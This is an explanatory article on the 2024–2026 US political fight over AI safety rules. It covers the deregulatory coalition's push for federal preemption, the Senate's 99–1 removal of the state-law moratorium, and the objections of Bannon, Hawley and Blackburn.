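# How the populist right and bipartisan opposition limited the campaign against AI safety rules

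## The campaign against AI safety rules and the bodies that decide

From 2024 onwards, a group of White House advisers, technology investors, AI companies and trade associations campaigned against AI safety rules in the United States. They worked to keep lawmakers from writing strict rules and to have federal law override existing state rules. Critics call the group anti-safety, while its members say they favour innovation and light regulation. A neutral name for it is "deregulatory coalition".

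The coalition got much of what it wanted from President Donald Trump but did worse elsewhere. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, and the coalition failed to stop safety laws in California and New York. Its opponents included most Democrats and the populist right, the part of the American right that distrusts large technology companies and speaks for workers, families and religious conservatives. Still, Congress passed no AI safety law, and several state bills died or were weakened.

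### What counts as a safety rule

The safety rules in this dispute apply mainly to developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, which laws usually define by the computing power used to train them. Such rules require developers to test their models for dangerous abilities, publish a plan for managing the risks and report serious incidents to the government. Some proposals also make developers liable for harm their models cause. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is one example. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025), written for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), presents the act as a warning. According to the paper, the version that the legislature passed requires developers to adopt a "safety and security protocol", describe their testing in detail and put safeguards in place against "unreasonable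 risk of critical harm".

Most state AI laws govern a particular use of AI, whereas a safety rule governs the model itself, ideally before anyone is harmed. A deepfake law, for example, punishes people who make or spread a faked image, and a child-protection law limits what a chatbot may do with a minor. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 fell somewhere in between. It addressed "algorithmic discrimination", the unfair treatment of people by automated decisions, but it placed duties on developers as well as on the businesses using their systems.

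MultiState (2025), which tracks state legislation, found that state legislators introduced over 1,000 AI bills in 2025. Only a small fraction would have imposed broad mandates on developers, and most of the new laws dealt with narrow matters such as deepfakes and fraud. The coalition repeatedly cites the figure of 1,000, which overstates how much safety regulation the states were writing.

A politician could oppose AI safety rules and still support other rules on AI. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who led the Senate effort to block state AI laws, had just steered a bill on non-consensual nude images through Congress, as The Texas Tribune (2025) reported. The bill made it a crime to share such images, real or AI-generated, and required platforms to take them down.

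### Who belonged to the coalition

David Sacks, a Silicon Valley investor whom Trump appointed "AI and crypto czar" in December 2024, was the central figure inside the White House. He was a special government employee, which allowed him to work 130 days in any twelve months. In March 2026 he left the post to co-chair the president's council of science and technology advisers, as Bose reported for Reuters. He seems to have lost little influence. Six months later CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, still described him as a top Trump adviser on AI, and he told the network that fear of the technology was "becoming a panic".

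Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz and a former Democrat, was the most prominent of the outside investors. He gave millions to Trump's 2024 campaign after President Joe Biden's attempts to regulate large technology companies, according to *Inside 'the Most Brutal Fight in Washington'* (Mitchell, 2026). Sriram Krishnan, who advised on AI policy under Sacks, had been a partner at Andreessen's firm. The firm backed Leading the Future, a $100 million super PAC (a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates). It was also a partner in the American Innovators Network, a lobby group for start-ups that promised in *AIN Calls on Senators to Support Pause on State AI Regulation* to mobilise advocates in all 50 states.

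As chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, Cruz controlled the text of the proposed ban. In June 2025 the committee's press release *ICYMI* collected endorsements from the US Chamber of Commerce, the National Association of Manufacturers, the National Retail Federation and the Consumer Technology Association, along with two conservative campaign groups, Americans for Prosperity and the Club for Growth. Support extended well beyond Silicon Valley, since retailers and manufacturers mostly buy AI rather than build it.

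The positions of the companies that build frontier models were harder to classify. In March 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, asked Congress for relief from the 781 state AI bills it had counted so far that year. In December it proposed a state law of its own, a California ballot measure on companion chatbots, the AI systems that people use for personal or emotional conversation. Bateman, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *The Most Likely Outcomes of Trump's Order Targeting State AI Laws*, cite these two moves as an example of the industry's mixed signals. By September 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, OpenAI wanted mandatory federal rules and had asked California to toughen a law it once fought, while its president helped to fund a super PAC seeking to override the states. Companies like OpenAI and the investors both wanted one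 national rule, but they disagreed about how much it should demand.

### The case for a single light rule

The coalition complains that state regulation is costly because fifty states can write fifty sets of rules, and a company that sells software nationally has to satisfy all of them. Perault and Ramaswamy observe that a large company may have hundreds or thousands of lawyers, while a start-up often has no general counsel. They cite research that found small companies' profits fell by 12% after Europe's privacy law took effect, while large companies' profits fell by less than 5%. They also argue that safety duties can make AI less safe, because a small developer that has to write assessments of catastrophic harm has less time to fix the routine faults that affect more people. They add that rules that cover a product's risks but not its benefits discourage useful releases.

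This is a serious argument against a law like Colorado's, which covered many kinds of developer. It is weaker against frontier safety laws, because their computing-power thresholds exclude most start-ups. These laws may still cover some start-ups, however. Perault and Ramaswamy point out that New York's legislators amended the RAISE Act to cover models made by distillation, in which a developer uses an existing model as the basis for a new one.

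Opponents of AI safety rules also point to competition with China. In February 2025, shortly after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled American ones, Perault told Marketplace (2025) that the United States faced a "Sputnik moment" and could not compete with a different law in each state. *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China* (Moriarty, 2026) reports that Sacks put the American lead at six to nine months in June 2026. If the lead is that short, a few months lost to compliance could use up much of it. In *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025), Josh Vlasto, a spokesman for Leading the Future, asked whether people would rather have the United States or China control the transition to AI.

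Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy institute, doubts that the states held the industry back. He notes that during the years when they supposedly did, American AI companies gained trillions of dollars in market value and kept a clear global lead. This is good evidence that the laws of 2025 did little damage, but it is a weaker answer to the White House's fear of what his colleague Alasdair Phillips-Robins describes as an explosion of state regulation in the year to come.

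The coalition's third argument is constitutional. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce between the states, and AI products routinely cross state lines. The investor Joe Lonsdale, in *Why Congress Should Protect AI Startups*, presents this as the most important fact in the debate. Perault and Ramaswamy go further by invoking the dormant Commerce Clause, a doctrine that lets courts strike down a state law even where Congress has done nothing, if the law's burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" relative to its local benefits. They argue that the RAISE Act could make a developer in another state liable merely because somebody else had built a New York service on its model.

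*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) is an obstacle to challenging state AI laws in court. In that case the Supreme Court upheld a California law against selling pork from cruelly confined animals. The majority reasoned that farmers could change all their operations to comply, run a separate line for California or stop selling there. Perault and Ramaswamy reply that an open-source developer has no such choice, since anyone can use a freely published model in New York. Six of the nine justices wanted to keep the balancing test, and four would have struck down the pork law, so the argument still has some chance. But *The Evidence Gap* (Ramaswamy and Perault, April 2026) argues that judges almost never have the data to do the balancing well. If that is right, it is a good reason to prefer an act of Congress to a lawsuit.

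### First successes in Washington

The new administration took up much of this case at once. In January 2025 Trump repealed Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. On 23 January he signed a replacement, which the Federal Register published as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It made "global AI dominance" the aim of federal policy, directed officials to find and undo any action under Biden's order that conflicted with that aim, and gave them 180 days to write a plan. The resulting AI Action Plan of July 2025 told agencies to keep AI funding away from states with "burdensome" AI rules. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, saw some leeway in the plan's promise not to interfere with "prudent laws". The law firm Baker Botts drew attention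 to a part that was hardly deregulatory, under which the federal government would take the lead in evaluating frontier models for national security risks.

### Who can decide what

The repeal and the replacement each took one signature. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies, not a statute, and the next president can withdraw it just as quickly. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, explains that a president generally cannot override state law alone. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, made the same point in a post that LAist quoted before Trump signed his December 2025 order against state AI laws. An order can still tell agencies to sue a state or look for grants they might withhold, but whether those efforts succeed depends on the courts.

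Preemption is the legal term for a federal law overriding state laws on the same subject. It rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which puts federal law above state law. In a16z's *Preemption, Explained*, the appellate lawyer Allon Kedem describes its forms. Congress can expressly forbid a type of state law. Federal law can also override a state law because nobody could obey both, or because the state law undermines the federal law's purpose. Finally, federal law can regulate a subject so completely that it leaves the states no room to act. Kedem adds that the federal law does not have to match the state laws it displaces.

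Congress could therefore override state safety laws without writing a federal one. A moratorium, as both sides used the word, would have barred states from enforcing their own AI laws for a fixed period. It did not mean a pause in AI development. Congress may forbid state laws, but it may not order states to pass laws or to enforce federal ones.

Preemption is hardest to pass in the Senate, where senators can hold up most bills by prolonging debate, a tactic called the filibuster. Ending a filibuster takes three-fifths of all senators, normally 60. The Congressional Research Service's *Filibusters and Cloture in the Senate* notes that most bills face at least two possible filibusters, one on whether to take up the bill and another on the bill itself. Republicans held 53 seats in 2025, so they needed Democratic votes to end a filibuster.

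Budget reconciliation avoids the problem because it lets budget measures pass with a simple majority. However, the Byrd Rule excludes matter "extraneous" to the budget instructions, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Senate's Byrd Rule* (2025) explains. The House had passed an outright ban on state AI regulation, which had no obvious place in a budget. Cruz rewrote it so that states that wanted a share of a $500 million AI programme would have to agree not to regulate AI. The Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on its rules, accepted this version. But a simple majority can also remove a provision from a budget bill, and 99 senators voted to remove this one after a compromise collapsed during the voting session, as Andrews reported in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*.

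The later contests involved two other routes. Unanimous consent passes a bill without a recorded vote unless any senator objects. The defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act, attracts unrelated measures because Congress passes it every year. When Congress left preemption out of that bill too, the administration turned to executive action, according to McGuireWoods Consulting's *Executive Order Targets State AI Regulation Through Federal Preemption* (2026).

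At the state level, a governor can veto a bill, as California's Gavin Newsom did with a frontier safety bill in 2024. Once signed, a state law stands until the legislature changes it, Congress preempts it or a court blocks it. Pressure can work before Congress or a court acts. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that Colorado rewrote its AI Act while lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI were still undecided.

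All this favours whoever wants no action. The coalition needed Congress to act to override the states, but it could avoid a federal safety law as long as Congress continued to do nothing. The table lists the main contests and their results as of late November 2026.

| Contest | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium on state AI laws in the budget bill | July 2025 | Senate removed it, 99–1 |
| Preemption in the defence bill | Late 2025 | Congress left it out |
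| Executive order against state AI laws | December 2025 | Trump signed it; it could not cancel any state law by itself |
| Frontier safety laws in California and New York | 2025 | Both became law |
| Bills in Utah, Florida and Texas | 2025–2026 | Failed or weakened |
| Colorado's AI Act | May 2026 | Legislature replaced it with a law based on notices |
| Federal AI bills | 2026 | No preemption statute and no safety law |
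| Elections to Congress | November 2026 | Democrats won the House |

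## What Bannon, Hawley and Blackburn objected to

The best-known Republican opponents of the coalition's plans were Steve Bannon, Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn, whose objections differed. Bannon, chief White House strategist in Trump's first term, hosts *War Room*, a podcast with a large following in Trump's MAGA ("Make America Great Again") movement. He feared for young people's jobs and wanted to stop companies from building machines that surpass humans. Hawley, a senator from Missouri, was most concerned about workers and children. Blackburn, a senator from Tennessee, wanted protections for musicians and children, and she was willing to override state laws once Congress had enacted those protections.

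### Bannon on jobs, billionaires and "AI amnesty"

In May 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs. Bannon told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that administrative, managerial and technical jobs for people under 30 would be "eviscerated", and that this would be a major issue in the 2028 presidential campaign. Axios' *MAGA's AI juggling act* (2025) reported that he gave his podcast audience the same warning while the administration was talking mostly about deregulation and the race with China. By January 2026 he was presenting job losses as a danger to Trump himself, telling Mitchell that fear of AI was a major reason the president was losing young voters. Trump's approval among them had fallen by 42 points in a year, but that figure alone does not show that AI was the cause.

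Bannon despised the industry leaders whose predictions he was repeating. In June 2025 Salon quoted him counting Amodei, Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman among "the four horsemen of the apocalypse", men he said wanted eternal life, money and power. His hostility came from a fear of the "singularity", a hypothetical point at which AI can improve itself and technological change escapes human control. Joe Allen, an author who works on *War Room*, told Salon that Bannon did not mean the horsemen literally, but Allen thought he was far more literal in calling transhumanism a blasphemy. Transhumanists hope to use technology to overcome natural human limits, including death. Bannon also had an older quarrel with Musk, his rival for influence over Trump, and had urged the president to nationalise Musk's rocket company, SpaceX.

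On *War Room*, Bannon and Mike Davis, who runs a conservative legal group called the Article III Project, referred to preemption as "AI amnesty". South Shore Press' *AI Rules Must Cover the Four Cs* reported that Davis explained the phrase on the show in December 2025, saying the technology companies had at first sought "total amnesty", meaning a federal law that would remove the states' rules and put nothing in their place. The label is loose, since an amnesty forgives past offences, while the moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for years. But it suited an audience used to hearing "amnesty" as a term of abuse in arguments over immigration. Davis's complaint was narrower than the slogan, because it left room for preemption with federal safeguards.

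### Hawley on work, children and corporate power

Hawley set out his case in a speech at the National Conservatism Conference in Washington in September 2025. He warned of a new caste system in which machines would displace truckers, cashiers and young professionals while the "tech barons" gained more power than ever (UnHerd, 2025). He spent much of the speech attacking transhumanism, and argued that to replace what is common in human life "means replacing common people" (Adams, 2025, *Hawley Decries Transhumanism as Elitists' Contempt for Common People*). He also condemned the companies for scraping other people's data to train their models, which The Blaze's *'Transhumanist goals'* (2025) presented as a threat to creative workers and to labour in general.

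Some conservatives disliked the speech. Pethokoukis (2025), in *Luddite's lament*, called it an "anti-AI screed" and recalled that in 2019 Hawley had complained of too little innovation and asked for a return to dreams of curing diseases and reaching the stars. Hawley's later statements were milder. In June 2026 he described AI as a tool that could be used for good or ill (*Hawley Op-Ed*, 2026).

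Hawley explained his concern about work most fully in a February 2026 interview with the magazine Compact. He said the greatest risk was that AI would replace workers instead of making them more productive. His reasoning was partly political, because he thought a republic needs independent citizens and people who cannot earn a living are not independent. It was also religious, since he followed the Puritans in regarding work as a calling. He therefore rejected a universal basic income, the regular payment to everyone that some technology leaders propose as a remedy for lost jobs. He thought it would replace wages but not the dignity of work. In June 2026 he took the same message to the convention of the Teamsters, a large union. According to Axios' *Republican Sen. Josh Hawley rips AI "cheerleaders," backs Teamsters union agenda* (2026), he told members that "mega corporations" had lost their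 moral compass, and he backed a bill to stop employers from dragging out contract talks.

To Hawley, AI safety mainly meant protecting children. He wrote in the op-ed that the most dangerous frontier of AI was "your child's bedroom", and he wanted to ban companion chatbots for minors. His GUARD Act would punish companies whose products solicit children sexually or coach them to harm themselves. He told Compact that others knew more than he did about technical and national security risks, although another of his bills deals with evaluating the risks of AI.

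Hawley also took up local anger about data centres, the large computing sites that run AI. He cited Festus, a Missouri city of about 14,000 people, where the council approved a $6 billion data centre after hours of questions from residents about electricity bills and water. A few weeks later, voters removed every council member who was up for re-election. Hawley wanted to make the companies supply their own power and protect local water. Bannon went further and endorsed a ban on building new data centres.

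Hawley opposed the moratorium early but did not defend every state law. He told Compact that some states were doing "ill-advised" things, that Congress could learn from the laws that worked, and that the country needed national guardrails. He called himself a conservative who did not believe in heavy-handed regulation.

### Blackburn and the ELVIS Act

Tennessee, Blackburn's home state, has a large music industry, and in March 2024 it passed the Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security (ELVIS) Act. Shearman & Sterling's *Tennessee Snatches "Voice" from the Jaws of Artificial Intelligence* described Tennessee as the first state to protect performers and songwriters from unauthorised AI copies of their voices, and said music supports more than 61,000 jobs there.

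The Tennessee General Assembly's *ELVIS Act* (2024) extended a law of 1984 that already covered a person's name, photograph and likeness. It added the voice, including any simulation of it, and gave every individual a property right in it. The act lets people sue over three kinds of conduct:

- using a person's voice or likeness, without consent, to advertise goods or raise funds;
- publishing, performing or distributing a person's voice or likeness, knowing that the person did not authorise it;
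- distributing a tool whose main purpose is to produce a particular person's voice or likeness, again knowing that the person did not authorise it.

A record company with an exclusive contract can sue on the artist's behalf. News, criticism, satire and parody are exempt to the extent that the First Amendment protects them. The rule on tools comes closest to regulating AI developers, but it probably doesn't cover general-purpose models, since they aren't built mainly to imitate one singer.

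The moratorium threatened laws of this kind. *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win for Children* (Blackburn, 2025) defends the ELVIS Act, an Arkansas law on copyright and sexually explicit AI images, and a North Dakota law against stalking people with robots or drones. Each law deals with a particular misuse of AI, and none resembles the frontier safety laws of California and New York. Blackburn's opposition to the moratorium therefore did not in itself mean that she supported those frontier safety laws.

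Senator Marsha Blackburn also did not oppose preemption as such. In a floor statement her office released in 2025, she said that Congress could not block the states until it had passed "federally preemptive legislation" of its own. She named the Kids Online Safety Act, which sets rules to protect minors from harmful material, and an online privacy law. In her op-ed, she added the NO FAKES Act, a federal bill similar to the ELVIS Act. Axios (2025) reported that in June 2025 she privately offered Ted Cruz a two-year moratorium in place of his ten-year one. Her version would have spared existing state AI laws, child-safety rules and civil lawsuits. She then agreed to a five-year version before abandoning it.

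Senator Marsha Blackburn's terms changed little over the following year. In December, her office's *Blackburn Unveils National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) promised "one federal rulebook" to protect the "4 Cs": children, creators, conservatives and communities. She told CNBC's Thomas that a federal preemption standard was "imperative". According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), by June 2026 she was leading talks with the White House on a trade in which Congress would override some state AI laws and the administration would support legislation on children's online safety and deepfakes. Blackburn was therefore an opponent the coalition could bargain with.

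### The factions on the right

Tim Estes, who founded a company that makes AI products for children, described four groups to Mitchell. The "accelerationists", who want AI to develop as fast as possible, include the technology investors around Trump. He said their opponents were populists concerned with jobs, social conservatives concerned with the family, and national security conservatives concerned with China. Estes believed these opponents made up more than 80% of Trump's base, but he cited no poll.

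Social conservatives base their objections on a view of human nature. Daniel Cochrane of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, told Mitchell that people who regard humans as programmable matter and people who believe in a soul will disagree about what it means to flourish. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies wanted the White House to give religious Americans a formal voice in AI policy. Not all believers wanted to slow AI down. Woolf, in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, describes a May 2025 letter in which a group of Christian ministers asked the White House for AI to accelerate "responsibly".

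Federalists cared mainly about who should regulate AI. Florida's Ron DeSantis said preemption "takes away our sovereignty", according to NBC News' *From Steve Bannon to Elizabeth Warren, bipartisan backlash erupts*. Arkansas's Sarah Huckabee Sanders and 16 other Republican governors told congressional leaders they supported American AI dominance but not a loss of state power. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, wanted her state to keep regulating AI lightly while still protecting children. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican congresswoman from Georgia, voted for the budget bill without knowing it contained the moratorium. She later said she would not destroy federalism to help develop "Skynet", the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films, according to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*.

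Populists, social conservatives and federalists could unite against the moratorium because it gave none of them anything. Blackburn's rulebook would divide them, because populists and social conservatives might accept it if the federal protections were strong enough, but a consistent federalist would object to any federal law that took the decision away from the states.

Marc Andreessen gave the investors' usual answer, that a "50-state patchwork is a startup killer", NBC News reported. An administration official told Mitchell that AI was controversial only because of who was pushing for it and where they came from.

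### Where the populists agree with AI safety researchers

AI safety researchers try to prevent advanced systems from causing catastrophes through misuse or loss of control. Bannon has come close to their position on testing. In May 2026 he and more than 60 other Trump allies signed a letter to the president, which Axios' *Scoop* (2026) first reported. They warned that the most powerful systems could already, or soon would, help people design biological weapons, break into critical infrastructure or manipulate financial markets. They asked for mandatory testing and government approval before release. Required approval amounts to a licence, which goes beyond the testing and reporting that most state safety bills have demanded.

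Some people belong to both camps. Brendan Steinhauser, a campaign strategist who signed the letter, runs the Alliance for Secure AI, a non-profit that argues for caution. In March 2026 Bannon also signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which calls for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Other signatories included Susan Rice, a senior adviser to Presidents Obama and Biden, and the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, according to Intelligibberish's *Steve Bannon and Susan Rice Agree* (2026).

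The reasons behind these demands often differ. Allen told Woolf that the attempt to build something greater than the human mind was among the "most blasphemous endeavors" imaginable. A safety researcher could accept such a system if someone found a way to control it, but Allen would still think it wrong to build. Blackburn's third "C", conservatives, refers to censorship. She shares a common complaint on the right that AI products are "woke", or biased towards the left, which has little to do with whether they are dangerous.

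Immigration is another populist grievance that safety research doesn't address. Before Trump took office, the activist Laura Loomer attacked the plan to appoint Sriram Krishnan as an AI adviser. Woolf describes the episode as part of a wider revolt against the skilled foreign workers technology companies rely on. Many safety researchers work at the same companies, so tighter visa rules could affect them too.

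In practice, the critics disagree most sharply over China. If the main danger is losing control of AI, a race with China makes it worse, and an agreement to slow down could help both countries. Hawley and Bannon, however, see China chiefly as an enemy to cut off. Hawley introduced a bill to ban trade in AI technology with China and American investment in Chinese AI, and both men objected to letting China have advanced American chips.

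### Bannon and Sanders at the Pro-Human Assembly

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from AI, organised the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington on 15 September 2026. Bannon spoke directly after Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, and praised his summary of the risks. Both attacked the power of technology billionaires. Shepard and Birnbaum (2026) reported in *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon* that Bannon accused AI executives of wanting to keep the profits while leaving the public with the risk, including the cost of any bailout.

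Sanders and Bannon disagreed about what to do next. Sanders said he would introduce a bill the following week to ban superintelligence, and called for a treaty with China to pause the development of advanced AI. Bannon wanted to "quarantine" the entire AI industry from the Chinese Communist Party before turning to rules at home, according to *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026). The two plans for China are hard to combine because a treaty depends on Beijing's cooperation.

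On domestic rules, Bannon preferred action by the president because legislation would be "enormously complicated and take a while". He had a point about speed, as Congress had passed no AI safety law. But a later president can withdraw an executive order, and Trump had no wish to issue the kind Bannon wanted. The day before the Assembly, Trump had dismissed existential fears about AI as "a hoax". In August, Straight Arrow News' *Populists on the left and right see AI as a threat* had contrasted Bannon, who wanted a president to use power against the technology industry, with Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus and wanted laws to limit concentrated power.

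The alliance has produced more publicity than votes. Bannon endorsed the proposal by Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a left-wing Democrat from New York, to ban new data centres. But in September 2026 the Senate bill had no co-sponsors and the 14 supporters of the House version were all Democrats, according to a Jerusalem Post (2026) report based on a *Wall Street Journal* article. Tim Sheehy, a Republican senator from Montana, used a populist argument against such limits, comparing the loss of data-centre jobs to the closure of mines and factories. The investor Joe Lonsdale called the critics the "BBC", for Bernie, Bannon and the Chinese Communist Party, although Bannon wanted to cut China off from American technology altogether.

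### How much influence Bannon had

Bannon has had little visible success with the president. Trump signed the December 2025 order against state AI laws despite Bannon's objections. Raw Story, citing The Hill, reported that other Republicans who disliked the order avoided criticising Trump directly. In May 2026 the White House prepared an order letting AI companies voluntarily submit their most advanced models for government testing up to 90 days before release. Although this was much weaker than the mandatory approval in Bannon's letter, Trump postponed the order three days after news of the letter broke, following calls from David Sacks, Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg. Kahn (2026) reports in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that Sacks feared voluntary vetting would turn into a licensing system.

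The best evidence for Bannon's influence comes from the July 2025 Senate vote on the moratorium. He and Davis spent the day before the vote attacking the moratorium on air and urging listeners to contact their senators. According to an account in TechYes, Republican staff and conservative technology lobbyists credited the outcome entirely to the two men. Woolf also reports that Blackburn's compromise with Cruz failed after Bannon and others angrily contacted her office.

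"Entirely" is too strong. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* points out that Republican governors had already come out against the moratorium. Advocacy groups had also sent Senate leaders a legal analysis suggesting that the compromise might not protect the laws Blackburn cared about, so she had her own reasons to withdraw. But Republicans held only 53 seats, and Woolf says Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson were already rebels. If those three held firm and every Democrat voted with them, one more Republican was enough to remove the moratorium, so pressure on a single office could matter a great deal.

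## The Senate's 99–1 vote against a ban on state AI laws

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, first proposed a moratorium on state AI laws in 2024, according to the Associated Press's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025). Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, proposed one for the 2025 budget bill. IAPP's *Competing Republican visions for tech policy in the 118th Congress* credits him with quickly winning over party leaders in both chambers and the White House. Ted Cruz raised the idea at a Senate hearing in May, where Sam Altman told him it was "very difficult to imagine" how OpenAI could comply with 50 sets of rules.

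### The ban in the House bill

PolitiFact noted that the House provision was only about 450 words long, in a bill that covered taxes, immigration and much else. Its main sentence, quoted in *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress*, barred states and local governments from enforcing "any law or regulation" on AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems for ten years. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Law Preemption Report* (2025) lists the narrow exceptions, which included laws that helped AI developers and "generally applicable" laws, which treat AI like any other technology.

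The ban would have covered existing laws as well as new ones. Forty-three states had enacted 131 AI regulations since 2016, according to a count by Stanford researchers that The Markup cited. In California alone, the ban threatened 20 laws in force and 30 proposals before the legislature.

The House passed the budget bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214 (Route Fifty, *House-passed budget bill includes state AI moratorium*, 2025). Less than two weeks later, Marjorie Taylor Greene disowned her vote and threatened to oppose the bill if it came back from the Senate with the AI provision still in it. If she had switched sides and everyone else had voted as before, the bill would have failed. House Speaker Mike Johnson still refused to drop the provision, which he considered vital for national security (Caldwell, *Speaker Johnson, Marjorie Taylor Greene at Loggerheads on Artificial Intelligence Regulation*,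 2025).

Greene was the only House Republican known to have regretted her vote because of the AI provision. *After muscling their bill through House, some Republicans have regrets* also mentions Mike Flood of Nebraska, but he regretted a clause that limited judges' power to punish people for contempt of court. Flood told the Washington Examiner that the AI ban had merit (*AI provision in 'big, beautiful bill' splits Republicans*). But in early June the House Freedom Caucus, a group of hardline Republicans, sent a letter asking the Senate to remove the provision. The group wrote that Congress "does not fully understand the implications" of AI, according to Spiegelstuff's *GOP squares off over AI ban* (2025).

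### A condition on federal money

Senate rules were a more immediate problem. Because the ban was not a budget measure, the Byrd Rule would allow it only as a necessary condition of one. The House had paired its ban with $500 million for the Commerce Department to update its own computer systems. Lawfare argued that nobody could plausibly call a ten-year ban on state laws a necessary condition of that spending. In 2021 the parliamentarian had advised against including a minimum-wage increase because its effects on the budget, though large, were "merely incidental".

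On 5 June Cruz's committee released a different version, which would withhold federal broadband subsidies from states that regulated AI. The subsidies came from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) programme, which helps states extend high-speed internet to places without it. BEAD already had $42.45 billion, and the budget bill would add $500 million, as Inside Global Tech's *Senate Parliamentarian Clears Revised State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Reconciliation Bill* (2025) explains. Cruz also renamed the moratorium a "temporary pause" in the text that the parliamentarian approved on 21 June, according to Axios' *AI moratorium rebranded temporary pause* (2025).

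Within days the parliamentarian reopened her review because senators disagreed about how much money was at stake. Cruz said the condition applied only to the new $500 million, while Democrats and outside observers thought it could affect the entire programme. Senate Democrats told Axios that on 27 June she ruled the provision could stay if its conditions applied only to the new money (*Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause*, 2025). Cruz called the issue "settled" in a Senate Commerce Committee release.

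But the older money could still be at risk, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* (2025). The Commerce Department had already committed the $42.45 billion to the states but had to approve their plans before they could spend it. If a state accepted any of the new money and then broke the moratorium, the department could take back the state's older funds too. Nationally, the old money was about 85 times the new money.

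Cruz's office agreed that a state could lose its older funds in this way, but said taking the new money was voluntary. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, replied that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick could make it compulsory by refusing to approve a state's broadband plan unless the state took the new money.

The coalition could not get both a strong ban and an easy passage through the Senate. If Cruz was right, the provision was much weaker than the House ban. The $500 million averaged $10 million per state, and a state could keep its AI laws by turning down its share. California, the state the coalition most wanted to restrain, could easily have done so. If Cantwell was right, the provision put pressure on every state but probably broke the rule that had let it into the bill.

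Arnold and Bullock (2025), two lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI, thought the text was broader than Cruz claimed. In *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium*, they judged that a court would most likely apply the condition to all $42.45 billion. They also thought AI companies could enforce the moratorium themselves, either by asking a federal court to block a state law or by citing the moratorium as a defence if a state sued them. The text barred states from enforcing AI laws and did not make the loss of funds the only penalty, and the Supreme Court had allowed airlines to sue under similar wording in a 1978 law.

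### Who opposed it and who wanted it

In May, a bipartisan group of 40 state attorneys general wrote to Congress to oppose the House ban. Most accounts use that figure, although Blackburn later counted 37. On 3 June, 260 state legislators from all 50 states sent their own letter. MacKenzie publicised it in *State Lawmakers Urge Congress to Drop AI Law Preemption* for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favours AI safeguards. The signatories were 130 Republicans, 129 Democrats and one independent, according to Pluribus News' *State lawmakers urge Congress to reject AI regulation moratorium*. They were a small share of the country's more than 7,000 state legislators, but the even split made it hard to present the opposition as a Democratic cause.

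The most awkward letter for Senate Republicans came from 17 Republican governors on 27 June, the day of the parliamentarian's second ruling. Their states were home to 32 of the Senate's 53 Republicans, including the majority leader, John Thune of South Dakota. Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas led the group, which did not include the governors of Texas or Florida. The Republican governors (2025) praised the budget bill as a whole but objected that Congress was "burying" the AI provision without a proper public debate. They defended Arkansas's rules on copyright and sexually explicit AI images and Utah's requirement to tell people when they are dealing with AI, but did not mention frontier models.

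Opponents outside government included the Teamsters, the civil rights group NAACP, the National Association of Evangelicals, the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress. Megan Garcia, a Florida mother who was suing a chatbot company over her son's suicide, wrote that the moratorium would give AI companies "a license to develop and market dangerous products with impunity".

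Steve Bannon and Mike Davis gave conservatives another reason to object. Axios (2025) reported that on 23 June Davis told Bannon's audience the moratorium would give large technology companies "the green light to censor conservatives". Florida and Texas had considered bills to stop social media companies from silencing conservative users, and Davis thought the moratorium would block such laws. He may have been right, since an algorithm that ranks or hides posts could count as an automated decision system. Cantwell's staff read the provision in much the same way, but they worried about state laws that protect children from harmful algorithms.

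Davis told the Associated Press that he had also lobbied Trump by text message, advising him to stay neutral despite what he described as heavy pressure from David Sacks, Lutnick and Cruz. Davis is the only source for this, but Trump did stay out of the public argument.

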